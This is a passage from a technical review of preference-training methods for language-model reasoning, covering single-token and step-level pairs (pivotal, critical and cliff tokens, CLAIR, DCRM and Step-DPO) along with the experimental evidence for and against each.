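Here p is the probability that the policy currently gives a token. In the standard setting, λ is 0.5 and the threshold τ is 0.87, so the term would apply to a correct 3 with a probability of 0.3 but not to a bracket with a probability of 0.99. It also applies to uncertain tokens in the shared opening, where DPO's gradient cancels. But it selects tokens only by the policy's confidence, not by the location of the error, so it would skip the one label that differs if the policy already gave the correct label a probability of 0.9.

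Fodeh and colleagues compared TAB-PO with supervised fine-tuning, plain DPO and five DPO variants, on six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of predicted items that are correct with the share of correct items the model found. Averaged over models and measures, TAB-PO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 3.8 points on PV-Miner and 5.8 on SciERC. It beat the best of the six other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. The largest gains were on SciERC's links, at 7.9 points for relations between terms and 10.1 for identifying mentions of the same thing.

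Plain DPO was much less effective. Depending on the model, it changed the score for SciERC relations by −1.3 to +2.7 points and the score for PV-Miner's main labels by −5.1 to +3.4 points. These results were poor, but nowhere near as bad as the collapse in the refusal experiment.

It is less clear that TAB-PO works because it selects the right tokens. The added term is supervised training on correct answers, which could help whichever tokens it is applied to. With Llama-3.2-3B, raising τ to 0.95 applied the term to more tokens but changed each PV-Miner score by less than half a point, so applying it to every token might do nearly as well.

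Lowering τ to 0.25 cut the score for PV-Miner's detailed labels from 78.1 to 48.6, far below the 70.7 that plain DPO reached. This is surprising because applying the term to fewer tokens should have moved the result towards plain DPO. One possible reason is that the term averages over the tokens it selects, so a low threshold puts its full weight on a few very unlikely tokens.

Fodeh and colleagues also tracked which tokens the updates affected during training. They separated content tokens, which carry a label, a passage or a link, from JSON punctuation and from other formatting, such as field names. Content tokens make up only 20% of the average PV-Miner answer and 13% of the average SciERC answer. The added term acted mostly on content tokens, especially early in training, and they received a larger share of the gradient than under the other methods. The margin between preferred and rejected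 answers remained large.

However, the content tokens include every label in the answer, and most labels are the same in both answers. The measurements are good evidence that training concentrated on content over formatting, but they don't establish that it concentrated on the label that was wrong.

### The case for small differences

Two chat answers can differ in length, tone, layout and correctness, and the preference label doesn't indicate which difference mattered. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that pairs with fewer irrelevant differences give a clearer signal. In their method, CLAIR, they take an answer from the model they want to train and ask a stronger model to improve it with minimal changes. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. In one of their examples, GPT-4-turbo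 corrects a count of Paris restaurants from 2 to 3, but it also rewords much of the surrounding text and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

They built four data sets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers, on which the model scored 41.45% before training. In each run, they made 18 passes over the data and tested the model after every pass. The table gives the change in points for the best pass and the mean over all passes, on the June 2024 version of the test. Shared tokens are the tokens found in both answers as a percentage of those found in either.

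| Data set | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | Edit distance in characters | DPO: best / mean | APO-zero: best / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of the rejected answer | Llama's own | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 / −1.68 | +7.65 / +2.93 |
| On-policy judge | better of two Llama answers | the other one | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 / +0.56 | +4.65 / +0.02 |
| Off-policy judge | better of two answers by other models | the other one | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 / −0.74 | +0.80 / −1.99 |
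| Stronger Preferred | new answer by GPT-4-turbo | Llama's own | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.70 / −2.72 |

APO-zero is one version of their new loss, Anchored Preference Optimization. With r⁺ and r⁻ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, it is

L = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

DPO's loss is the same for rewards of 1 and −1 as for rewards of −1 and −3, since the gap is 2 in both cases. The APO-zero loss is −0.46 in the first case and −0.22 in the second, so it favours the solution in which the preferred answer has become more likely. A second version, APO-down, lowers the probability of both answers and suits data whose preferred answers are worse than what the model already writes.

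The best result, a gain of 7.65 points with CLAIR and APO-zero, closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. Stronger Preferred controls for the quality of GPT-4-turbo's writing, because GPT-4-turbo also wrote its preferred answers, but from scratch rather than as revisions. With APO-zero, even the best pass on this data left Llama worse than before. The GPT-4-turbo answers were still useful, since supervised fine-tuning on them gained up to 2.45 points. The damage seems to have come from contrasting them with Llama's answers, from which they differed in many ways.

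CLAIR's results depend on the loss and the test. With DPO, its best pass gained 0.55 points, against 4.00 for pairs of Llama's own answers. On the August 2024 questions, the gains were nearly equal, at 5.05 and 5.20. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 5.08 points, and Llama's own pairs with APO-down gained 7.63. The two data sets have similar edit distances, so how much the answers in a pair differ can hardly be the main reason for any gap in results.

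Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tried to measure useful and irrelevant differences separately. They give each pair the score

DCRM = (σ(Δr) − 0.5) / (Δe + Δp + 1)

Δr is a reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected answer. Δe is the number of token edits between the answers, and Δp is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator represents the difference that training should teach, and the denominator represents the total difference.

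Huang and Goyal trained three chat models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with DPO on a range of data sets. A data set's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain in AlpacaEval win rate. The correlation was −0.51 for edit distance alone, −0.55 for the difference in log-probability and 0.43 for the reward margin. The data sets also differed in which models wrote the answers, so these correlations don't establish a cause.

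Comparing different pairs chosen from the same pool of answers came closer to a controlled test. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choosing by DCRM instead of by reward margin alone raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it made almost no difference, with 22.4% either way. Close pairs were of little use without a clear difference in quality. Choosing the closest pairs without considering reward margin gave Llama-2 a win rate of only 14.8%, up from 12.6% before training.

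### Whether the findings conflict

The size of a "small" difference varies widely across these experiments. Razin and colleagues' first pairs differ in one token, and many of Fodeh and colleagues' differ in one label. CLAIR pairs differ by about 1,100 characters on average, and the pairs that Huang and Goyal selected by DCRM still differ by about 340 to 460 tokens. The CLAIR and DCRM results therefore support removing some irrelevant differences between long chat answers, but they are not evidence about correcting a single digit.

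The choice of loss may account for part of the disagreement. CLAIR and TAB-PO both did best with a loss that helps keep the preferred answer's probability high. Plain DPO gained little when trained on TAB-PO's records, and little on the June questions when trained on CLAIR pairs. These results suggest that close pairs work well as long as something keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling. However, plain DPO gained about 5 points on the August questions with CLAIR pairs, which is evidence against this explanation.

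A better explanation of the refusal result is that most of its pairs contained no useful training signal. If both answers refuse, it hardly matters which one is preferred, and training on random labels did about the same damage. In the factorisation pair, the difference between the answers is the error. Plain DPO didn't cause a collapse on records with one wrong label, where the difference also matters. So the refusal experiment is probably a poor guide to what happens when a developer corrects a digit.

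Selecting pairs by CHES score and by DCRM would lead to opposite decisions about a one-digit correction. The average pair of Llama-2's own answers had a reward margin of 0.028, 427 token edits and a log-probability difference of 32. A pair with these values has a DCRM of 0.000015. The factorisation pair, cut off at the digit that differs, has one edit and a log-probability difference of 0.69. With the same reward margin, its DCRM would be 0.0026, about 170 times as high, and it would still be higher with a hundredth of that margin. Its CHES score is zero, which is high on that scale. A developer who selected pairs by DCRM would therefore rank this one near the top, while one who kept only the lowest CHES scores would probably discard it. The data sets behind both scores contain mostly long answers with many differences, so there is little evidence to support either choice for a pair this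 close.

To separate the explanations, an experiment would need to vary the size of the difference and its usefulness independently. It could start from problems that a model gets wrong at a known token. For each wrong solution, the same writer would produce three correct ones: one that changes only the wrong digit and whatever follows from it, one that also rewords the rest, and one written from scratch. A fourth set would pair two correct solutions that differ only in a word that doesn't affect correctness, such as "so" and "thus".

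The researchers would then train copies of one model on each set for the same number of steps, with plain DPO, DPO plus a supervised term, APO-zero, and the supervised term alone. They would record the probability of the correct digit (or of the preferred word in the harmless pairs), which tokens gain probability, and the accuracy on new problems. They would also cut off some of the one-digit pairs right after the digit to measure how much the shared ending contributes.

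If similarity itself causes the harm, plain DPO should lower the preferred token's probability in both the one-digit pairs and the harmless pairs, and the drop should be smaller when the solutions differ more. If irrelevant differences are the problem, accuracy on new problems should fall as rewording increases, whichever loss the researchers use. If the supervised term alone does as well as the other methods, the gains come from more training on correct solutions, and the comparison with wrong ones adds little.

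## Resampling experiments that find the token deciding the outcome

To correct a single digit, a developer first has to know which one to correct. Comparing a right solution with a wrong one rarely shows this, because two solutions written independently can differ in almost every line while only one difference affects the answer. Resampling is a more direct test, in which researchers cut a solution off at some point, let the model finish it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer.

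### Success probability

The success probability at a point in a solution is the chance that the model, continuing from there, gets the final answer right. Researchers estimate it by sampling continuations from the model, called rollouts. If 16 of 64 rollouts end in the right answer, the estimate is 0.25. Repeating this after every token gives a curve, and a deciding token is one where the curve rises or falls sharply.

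The success probability before a token is the average of the values that would follow each possible token v, weighted by the probability π(v) that the model writes it:

p_before = Σ π(v) × p_after(v)

In the factorisation of 1092, suppose again that the model gives 3 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.6. Also suppose that 90% of continuations succeed after a 3, 10% after a 7, and none after any other token. Then p_before is 0.27 + 0.06 = 0.33. Writing the 7 lowers the success probability by 0.23, and writing the 3 raises it by 0.57.

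A token with probability π can therefore lower the success probability by at most 1 − π. If the model was nearly certain to write the token, the success probability before it already included the token's effect. So a mistake that the model makes every time doesn't change the curve, which is equally low before and after it.

Estimates from a limited number of rollouts are also noisy. With 64 rollouts and a true value of 0.5, about one estimate in twenty falls outside 0.38 to 0.62. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models to study how much of the movement in curves of such estimates is noise. It builds on *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which tracks the whole distribution of final answers and looks for tokens that would lead to a very different outcome if replaced.

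The curves jumped constantly with 20 samples per position, but with 1,000 they were almost smooth apart from sharp changes at a few points. The disagreement between independent estimates shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected from pure sampling noise. Most small movements in these curves are therefore noise, and a method for finding deciding tokens has to separate the few real changes from them.

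### Pivotal Token Search

Microsoft used deciding tokens as training data for phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, call them pivotal tokens and find them with a recursive search:

1. Take a question with a checkable answer and a complete solution to it. Estimate the success probability at the start and end of the solution.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, drop the segment.
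3. Otherwise, split the segment in two, estimate the success probability at the split and repeat the procedure on each half.
4. When a segment with a large enough change is down to one token, keep that token as pivotal.

In the report's illustration, the threshold is a change of 0.2 in either direction. If a 256-token solution contains a single jump, the search finds it in eight splits, so it needs about 10 estimates instead of the 257 needed for a full curve.

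The search can miss pivotal tokens because a fall and a recovery inside the same segment can cancel out. If the success probability goes from 0.69 down to 0.16 and back up to 0.80, the ends of the segment differ by only 0.11 and the search skips the segment. Abdin and colleagues note that the method finds every pivotal token only if the success probability moves in nearly one direction. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimated success-probability curves, with 128 rollouts per point, for correct solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Depending on the model, only 15% to 45% of the curves rose without a substantial drop.

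Abdin and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard questions. They then turned each pivotal token into a preference pair. The prompt is the question plus the solution up to that token. The preferred answer is a single token that raises the success probability, and the rejected answer is a single token that lowers it. Both tokens come from rollouts the search already produced.

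These pairs are nearly identical and have no text after the token that differs, so none of the training signal can leak into later text. Abdin and colleagues also preferred them to whole solutions because a correct solution can contain tokens that make success less likely. In one correct solution that they analysed, written by GPT-4o, the token "negative" sharply raised the chance of success and a later "(a" sharply lowered it. Ordinary DPO would treat the whole text as preferred and reinforce the harmful "(a", and would do so strongly because the model had given that token a probability of only 0.12.

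The resulting data set had about 250,000 examples: 132,859 for multiple-choice questions, 76,552 for mathematics, 16,080 for Python, 21,806 for other programming languages, and 3,000 for safety and unknown facts. After supervised fine-tuning, phi-4 went through one round of DPO on this data and a second on about 850,000 pairs of full-length answers that GPT-4o had judged. The table gives scores at each stage.

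| Benchmark | Fine-tuned only | One-token pairs | Full-length pairs | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
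| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The one-token pairs account for all of the gain on MATH and most of the gain on GPQA. This was early evidence that training on isolated tokens could improve a model on problems it had not seen, but much weaker evidence that the search picked the right tokens. The two rounds used different questions, sources of answers and judges, and neither compared the chosen pairs with one-token pairs from random positions. The gain of almost ten points on ArenaHard is also hard to explain by the correction of specific mistakes in mathematics and code.

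### Critical tokens

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran 64 rollouts after every token of a wrong solution to find where it becomes hopeless. The critical token is the first one after which no rollout succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% at every later point.

They found such a token in all 100 wrong solutions they took from the MATH training set and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. This is not very surprising, because every solution ends in a wrong answer, so its success probability has to reach zero somewhere.

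Replacing the critical token is a more informative test. Lin and colleagues cut each solution just before that token, barred the model from writing it, and let the model continue. About 30% of single attempts then succeeded, and in over 90% of cases at least one of 64 attempts did. In their main example, the model always fails after writing "owed" but often succeeds if it writes "paid" instead.

They did not compare this with replacing another nearby token. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Finding the Cracks*, using 100 wrong GSM8K solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing tokens that their own method had flagged as likely critical improved accuracy much more than replacing random tokens, so location seems to matter.

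To use critical tokens in training without running rollouts on every solution, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on wrong ones. Each token of a wrong solution then gets a score sₜ between 0 and 1:

log sₜ = 2 log P⁺(yₜ) − log P⁻(yₜ) − log Z

P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the two copies give the token, and Z makes the scores add up to 1 over the vocabulary. A low score marks a token that is typical of wrong solutions and unusual in correct ones. Their training method, cDPO, leaves the preferred solution's implicit reward unchanged and weights each token in the rejected solution:

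rejected reward = Σₜ (1 − sₜ) × β log(π(yₜ)/π_ref(yₜ))

cDPO raised average accuracy across three models on GSM8K from 67.0% to 77.2%. Plain DPO reached 70.5%, and DPO with an added supervised term reached 75.4%. On MATH500, average accuracy was 30.1% before training, 33.4% with cDPO, 29.4% with plain DPO, and 32.3% with DPO plus the supervised term.

The supervised term alone thus achieves most of cDPO's advantage over plain DPO. When two solutions share an opening, plain DPO's upward and downward pushes on the shared tokens cancel. cDPO gives the downward push a weight of only 1 − sₜ, which leaves a net upward push of sₜ on each shared token and so works like a supervised term on that text. Some of cDPO's gain may therefore come from this side effect rather than from the penalty on critical tokens. Other methods also weight tokens in the DPO loss but choose the weights differently.

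### Cliff tokens

A critical token marks the end of a decline that may have begun much earlier. Ko and colleagues look for the drops themselves. In their definition, a cliff token is one at which the estimated success probability falls by more than

τ + 1.645 × √( p_before(1 − p_before)/N + p_after(1 − p_after)/N )

N is the number of rollouts at each position, here 64. The square root is the standard error of the difference between two estimates, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided test at the 95% level. The base threshold τ is 0.1. A fall from 0.69 to 0.34 counts as a cliff because the drop of 0.35 exceeds the threshold of 0.24 for that pair. The threshold ranges from 0.18 to 0.24 over all possible pairs of values.

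Ko and colleagues applied this to seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (a newer set of grade-school problems), 100 from MATH500 and all 30 from AIME 2025. Of the 1,610 solutions, 358 contained cliff tokens, for a total of 709.

To test whether cliffs cause failures, they took the wrong solutions that contained a cliff and resampled each one from just before and just after its first cliff token. They used fresh rollouts, which matters because the original ones had been selected for showing a large drop. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, with 21 such solutions, a single new attempt succeeded 60% of the time from before the token and 23% from after it. The 95% interval for the difference is 23 to 50 percentage points.

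For every model and every solution, at least one of 64 attempts from before the cliff succeeded. This adds little, because the definition already requires an estimated success probability of at least 0.18 before the cliff, which makes 64 failures in a row very unlikely. When the attempts started after the cliff, the share of solutions with at least one success in 64 attempts ranged from 67% to 100%.

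Ko and colleagues sort cliffs into three types, according to how the model came to write the token:

- At a deterministic cliff, the model was nearly certain. The token was its top choice, with a probability above 99%.
- At an uncertain cliff, the token was the top choice but the model gave real weight to alternatives.
- At a sampled-off cliff, the token was not the top choice, and the model wrote it by the luck of the draw.

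The table shows the share of each type and the success rate of a single new attempt started before or after the first cliff. The number of wrong solutions tested is in brackets.

| Model | Deterministic / uncertain / sampled-off (%) | GSM1K: before / after | MATH500: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48 / 34 / 18 | 0.43 / 0.28 (4) | 0.45 / 0.34 (9) |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 / 36 / 19 | 0.38 / 0.36 (4) | 0.58 / 0.43 (9) |
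| Gemma-3-4B | 45 / 30 / 21 | 0.67 / 0.49 (8) | 0.48 / 0.39 (14) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 / 42 / 28 | 0.63 / 0.38 (20) | 0.44 / 0.31 (21) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 / 25 / 53 | 0.60 / 0.23 (21) | 0.54 / 0.27 (27) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 / 25 / 55 | 0.59 / 0.32 (20) | 0.47 / 0.15 (21) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 / 29 / 62 | 0.52 / 0.20 (31) | 0.43 / 0.23 (22) |

Sampled-off tokens make up only 3% to 5% of the tokens in these solutions but 18% to 62% of the cliffs, so sampling a token other than the model's top choice is a common cause of failure. To check this, Ko and colleagues replaced the sampled token with the model's top choice at 17 sampled-off cliffs from Qwen3-8B. The success probability rose in 15 cases.

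### Cliffs that are probably noise

Deterministic cliffs are puzzling because a token with a probability above 0.99 can lower the success probability by at most 0.01, yet a cliff requires a drop of at least 0.18. All seven models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% to 95% of the probability, so such a token was the only one available, and every rollout started just before it would write it next. Rollouts from before and after the token therefore estimate the same success probability, and barring some technical artefact, any difference between them is noise.

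The test allows for noise, but it runs at every token. If the success probability is 0.5 both before and after a token, two estimates from 64 rollouts will still differ enough to count as a cliff about 3 times in 1,000. A stretch of 300 such tokens would produce about one false cliff on average.

If false alarms are equally common at all tokens, those at deterministic tokens give a rough estimate of the total. Deterministic tokens make up 69% of Qwen3-8B's tokens and 48% of its cliffs, so about 70% of its cliffs (0.48/0.69) would be false. The same calculation gives about a third for Llama-3.1-8B and about an eighth for Llama-3.2-1B. These estimates are crude because false alarms are more likely where the success probability is near 0.5.

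Other results fit this reading. Resampling from before the cliff generally helps least in the models with the most deterministic cliffs. Raising τ from 0.1 to 0.2, which would remove nearly all false alarms, cuts the number of cliffs from 709 to 202. When Ko and colleagues measured the drop over blocks of four tokens, they recovered only 41% of the cliffs. They attribute this to drops that reverse within the block, but a false drop would also disappear at the next independent estimate.

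These problems undermine the finding that larger models shift from unlucky draws to confident failures. The share of deterministic cliffs grows with size within each family, but it would also grow if larger models had fewer real cliffs mixed in with the false ones. The main result for the Llama models still stands, because it is large and based on fresh rollouts.

### Training on one token at a time

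Ko and colleagues also trained on cliffs, using a method called Cliff-DPO. They searched for cliffs in solutions to the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. At each cliff, they took the model's ten most likely tokens and ran 64 rollouts after each. Every candidate that didn't count as a cliff became the preferred answer in a pair, with the cliff token as the rejected one. They applied the ordinary DPO loss to these single-token pairs. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500, in that order.

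| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 78.2 / 48.1 | 39.3 / 36.0 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 57.0 / 51.6 |
| DPO on whole solutions | 83.2 / 78.4 / 47.6 | 40.8 / 35.7 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 56.6 / 52.6 |
| cDPO | 84.7 / 81.7 / 49.1 | 45.1 / 41.4 / 26.3 | 66.4 / 61.4 / 54.0 |
| Cliff-DPO, deterministic | 82.1 / 78.1 / 48.5 | 41.5 / 36.2 / 26.6 | 63.7 / 57.3 / 51.9 |
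| Cliff-DPO, uncertain | 84.6 / 79.6 / 50.8 | 44.5 / 37.4 / 27.9 | 66.8 / 62.0 / 53.7 |
| Cliff-DPO, sampled-off | 83.1 / 78.3 / 49.1 | 45.6 / 40.4 / 29.6 | 66.8 / 62.9 / 54.9 |

Uncertain and sampled-off cliffs gave larger gains than deterministic ones in every column, with very little training signal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss with uncertain cliffs covered 20,848 token positions, compared with about 2 million for DPO on whole solutions and 3.2 million for cDPO. The two Llama models showed no clear gain on AIME 2025, where they scored below 1% throughout.

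Deterministic cliffs supplied the fewest pairs, so the comparison between types partly reflects differences in the amount of data. When Ko and colleagues cut all three sets to the same size, the other two types still did better for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B, but mostly by about one point. For Llama-3.2-1B, deterministic cliffs now did best on GSM8K and GSM1K. If those cliffs are false alarms, their two-point gain on GSM8K must have some cause other than avoiding bad tokens, and that unknown cause may also explain part of the other sets' gains.

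Training hardly changed how likely the models were to write deterministic cliff tokens. On problems outside the training data, these tokens had an average probability of 99.9% before training, and training on deterministic cliffs lowered it by at most 0.06 percentage points. Training on uncertain cliffs lowered the probability of uncertain cliff tokens by 1.6 to 5.0 points, depending on the model.

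This follows from how a model turns logits into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and training widens the gap between the preferred and rejected logits by 2. A rejected token with a probability of 56% falls to 15%, while one at 99.9% falls only to 99.3%. Ko and colleagues conclude that a preference this strong is hard to overcome by training. If the cliff was a false alarm, overcoming the preference would also have gained nothing.

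Even the pairs that improved accuracy changed the probabilities of held-out tokens less than the gains might suggest. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on sampled-off cliffs lowered the average probability of held-out tokens of this kind from 20.1% to 20.0%, while accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.9 points. Either the relevant changes happened at other tokens, or the training helped in some more general way.

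### Deciding tokens and error tokens

Which token is the deciding, or critical, one depends on how well the particular model can continue from it, whereas an error token is false whoever writes it. Lin and colleagues compared the two by asking people to mark the error token in the wrong solutions. The critical token differed from the error token in 65% of the GSM8K solutions, coming before it 33 times and after it 32 times. The two differed in 87% of the MATH solutions, where the critical token came before the error 56 times and after it 31 times.

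A deciding token can come before the error when the model makes a valid choice that it then often fails to follow through correctly. Abdin and colleagues observe that pivotal tokens "often are not actual mistakes". In one of their algebra examples, the model can validly clear the fractions from an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Phi-4 succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies, so the first token of the other method becomes the rejected answer. In a physics example, the two tokens continue a sentence that starts with "Given" in different ways, and neither continuation is false.

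The deciding token can also come after the error, if the model might still notice it. In that case, the model loses its chance to recover only when it uses the wrong number in a later step.

In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B miscalculates a value as 443 while solving an AIME 2025 problem. The solution has two cliffs, where the success probability falls from 0.69 to 0.34 and from 0.44 to 0.16, but neither is at the 443. A teacher would mark the 443 as the error, while a method based on rollouts would train the model on the tokens at the two cliffs.

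Which of the two a developer should correct depends on the goal. Training on deciding tokens, including valid steps that often lead to wrong answers, makes sense if the goal is to raise the share of right answers. But a model trained this way learns to avoid multiplying by each denominator in turn, rather than to do it correctly. The label "rejected" is also ambiguous, because it can mean false, risky or merely unlucky.

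Rollouts also count any right answer as a success, however the model reached it, so a token that sets up a good guess would look like one that solves the problem. Bachmann and colleagues found correct solutions whose success probability stayed near zero until just before the end, and they link almost all of them to guessing. Such solutions made up 20% of the correct solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B and none of those by Qwen3-32B.

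The opposite gap is probably more serious for correcting facts. If a model always writes the same wrong date, every rollout contains the error and no cliff appears at the date. Ko and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit. In 30 wrong solutions by Llama-3.2-1B to AIME problems, the success probability never reached 0.05, so there was no cliff to detect. Finding a confident error requires either forcing the model to write an alternative it would almost never choose or having someone who knows the right answer mark the error.

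### Recovery after a wrong turn

The solution with the miscalculated 443 ends in the right answer. After the second cliff, the model writes "But wait" and starts checking its arithmetic, and the success probability climbs to 0.80. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 32% reached the right answer. The share rose with model size, from 28% to 52% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and from 23% to 35% for Llama. Ko and colleagues see this as a sign of better self-correction in larger models. That may be right, but a solution doesn't have to recover from a false cliff, and the larger models probably have more false cliffs.

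Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, split a small reasoning model's competition solutions into segments and had Gemini 3 Pro mark the invalid ones, with people checking its labels. More than 85% of the points where a solution turned invalid were in the first 30% of the solution. The model then usually continued with reasoning that was plausible in itself but built on the mistake. For just over 20% of the failed solutions, resampling from the last valid segment produced at least one successful continuation.

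That is far below the 100% that Ko and colleagues reached with 64 attempts from before a cliff. The main reason is probably selection. A cliff can occur only where the model had a fair chance of reaching the answer, while many of Zhu and colleagues' problems may have been too hard from the start. On such problems, rewriting the first wrong line would fix a real error but would not be enough to get the model to the answer.

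Knowing where an error is doesn't guarantee a repair in other settings either. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied four open models and found that fewer than 40% of correction attempts succeeded even with the error localised.

### The cost of finding one token

Estimating a full curve takes a lot of compute because every position needs its own set of complete continuations. For a solution of T tokens and N rollouts per position, the model generates about NT²/2 tokens. At 64 rollouts, that is about 2.9 million tokens for a 300-token solution and 128 million for a 2,000-token one. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours on their 1,610 solutions, not counting the search for training pairs. Each solution took roughly 0.5 GPU-hours for GSM1K, 3 for MATH500 and 7.5 for AIME.

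Most ways of spending less on rollouts give up some precision. One is to space the rollouts further apart, but Bigelow and colleagues found that at intervals of 16 tokens, the estimates around a sharp change were so poor that the method effectively missed it. They got better results by pooling neighbouring positions, using an algorithm that looks for sudden changes in the curve and averages the estimates between them. With 30 samples per position, this helps about as much as taking 3.3 times as many samples. For the largest changes, though, the smoothed curve was slightly less accurate than the raw data.

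Lin and colleagues estimate that scoring tokens with two fine-tuned copies of the model takes 0.002% as much computation as rollouts. This figure is too low because they count a pass over a whole solution as equal to generating one token, but it stays below 1% even when multiplied by a few hundred tokens per pass.

Shi and colleagues avoid extra training too. They reword the question several times, place the original solution after each version and flag every position where the model's top choice is no longer the token in the solution. This takes one pass per rewording. The method finds tokens that depend on how the question is phrased, which only partly overlap with deciding tokens.

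Rollouts can also be used to train a detector that needs less compute. *Reject Only Critical Tokens* (2025) describes a small classifier that predicts whether a token is pivotal from the model's hidden state, the token's probability and the spread of the alternatives. It is meant to speed up generation by letting a large model accept a small model's draft except at pivotal tokens. Such a classifier could also mark positions for preference training with almost no compute, but its training labels would have the same sampling noise as the rollouts used to produce them.

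## Preference training on whole answers, steps and tokens compared

A developer who knows roughly where a solution went wrong still needs a training method that uses that knowledge. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that with ordinary preference labels, a solution with one arithmetic slip is rejected just like one that is wrong throughout. They instead have a small language model grade each solution, giving about 0.5 to the first kind and 0.2 to the second. The grade measures how good a solution is but doesn't show where it failed. Other methods change which parts of an answer the loss covers, or how much each part counts.

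### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, moved the comparison from whole answers to single steps. They build each training example in three stages:

1. The model solves a problem in numbered steps, and they keep the solution if its final answer is wrong.
2. GPT-4 or a person checks the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The model continues several times from the last correct step. They keep a continuation that reaches the right answer, and its first step becomes the preferred one.

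The loss is the DPO loss with the correct steps s₁ … sₖ₋₁ moved into the prompt:

L = −E { log σ( β log [π(s⁺ | x, s₁ … sₖ₋₁) / π_ref(s⁺ | x, s₁ … sₖ₋₁)] − β log [π(s⁻ | x, s₁ … sₖ₋₁) / π_ref(s⁻ | x, s₁ … sₖ₋₁)] ) }

In the divisor problem, the Step-DPO prompt would include the correct line that finds A = 1092. The preferred step is 1092 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, and the rejected step is 1092 = 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13. Whole-answer DPO would also train on the last line, which Step-DPO leaves out. That line is 2 + 3 + 7 + 13 = 25 in the preferred solution and 2 + 7 + 13 = 22 in the rejected one. The second sum correctly adds the wrong list of primes, so whole-answer DPO makes the model less likely to add correctly there.

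Lai and colleagues give a different reason for Step-DPO, which is that most wrong solutions start out right, so rejecting the whole solution also rejects its correct early steps. This is true when the two solutions were written independently. When they share their opening, as in this pair, the gradients on the opening cancel, and Step-DPO gives exactly the same loss as ordinary DPO on the two solutions cut off after the factorisation.

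Step-DPO pairs are usually much less alike than these two factorisations. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to reduce −2505 modulo 12 and writes −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30. Replacing 30 with the correct result, 15, would have fixed the step. The preferred step is instead to divide −2505 by 12, which leaves a remainder of −9, and add 12 to get 3. Training on this pair therefore favours one method over another as well as correct arithmetic.

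Lai and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 correct the wrong step. Qwen2-7B scored 54.8% on the MATH test after supervised fine-tuning. It reached 55.1% with GPT-4's corrections and 55.8% with steps it had generated itself. They suggest that the model assigns low probability to GPT-4's wording and so learns little from it. A one-digit edit mostly avoids this problem because the model generated everything except the digit.

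With 5,000 training examples, ordinary DPO brought the same model to 55.0% and Step-DPO brought it to 55.8%. Qwen2-72B started at 61.7% and reached 62.5% with DPO and 64.1% with Step-DPO. Step-DPO's advantage amounts to about 40 of the 5,000 test problems for the smaller model and 80 for the larger one. With the full 10,000 examples, the larger model reached 64.7%, while the smaller one stayed at 55.8%.

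### Full-Step-DPO

Step-DPO needs someone to find the first error, and it ignores every later step. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, instead train on all steps and weight each one by a score from a process reward model. In the gradient, step i of a solution gets the weight

αᵢ = exp(±γrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(±γrⱼ)

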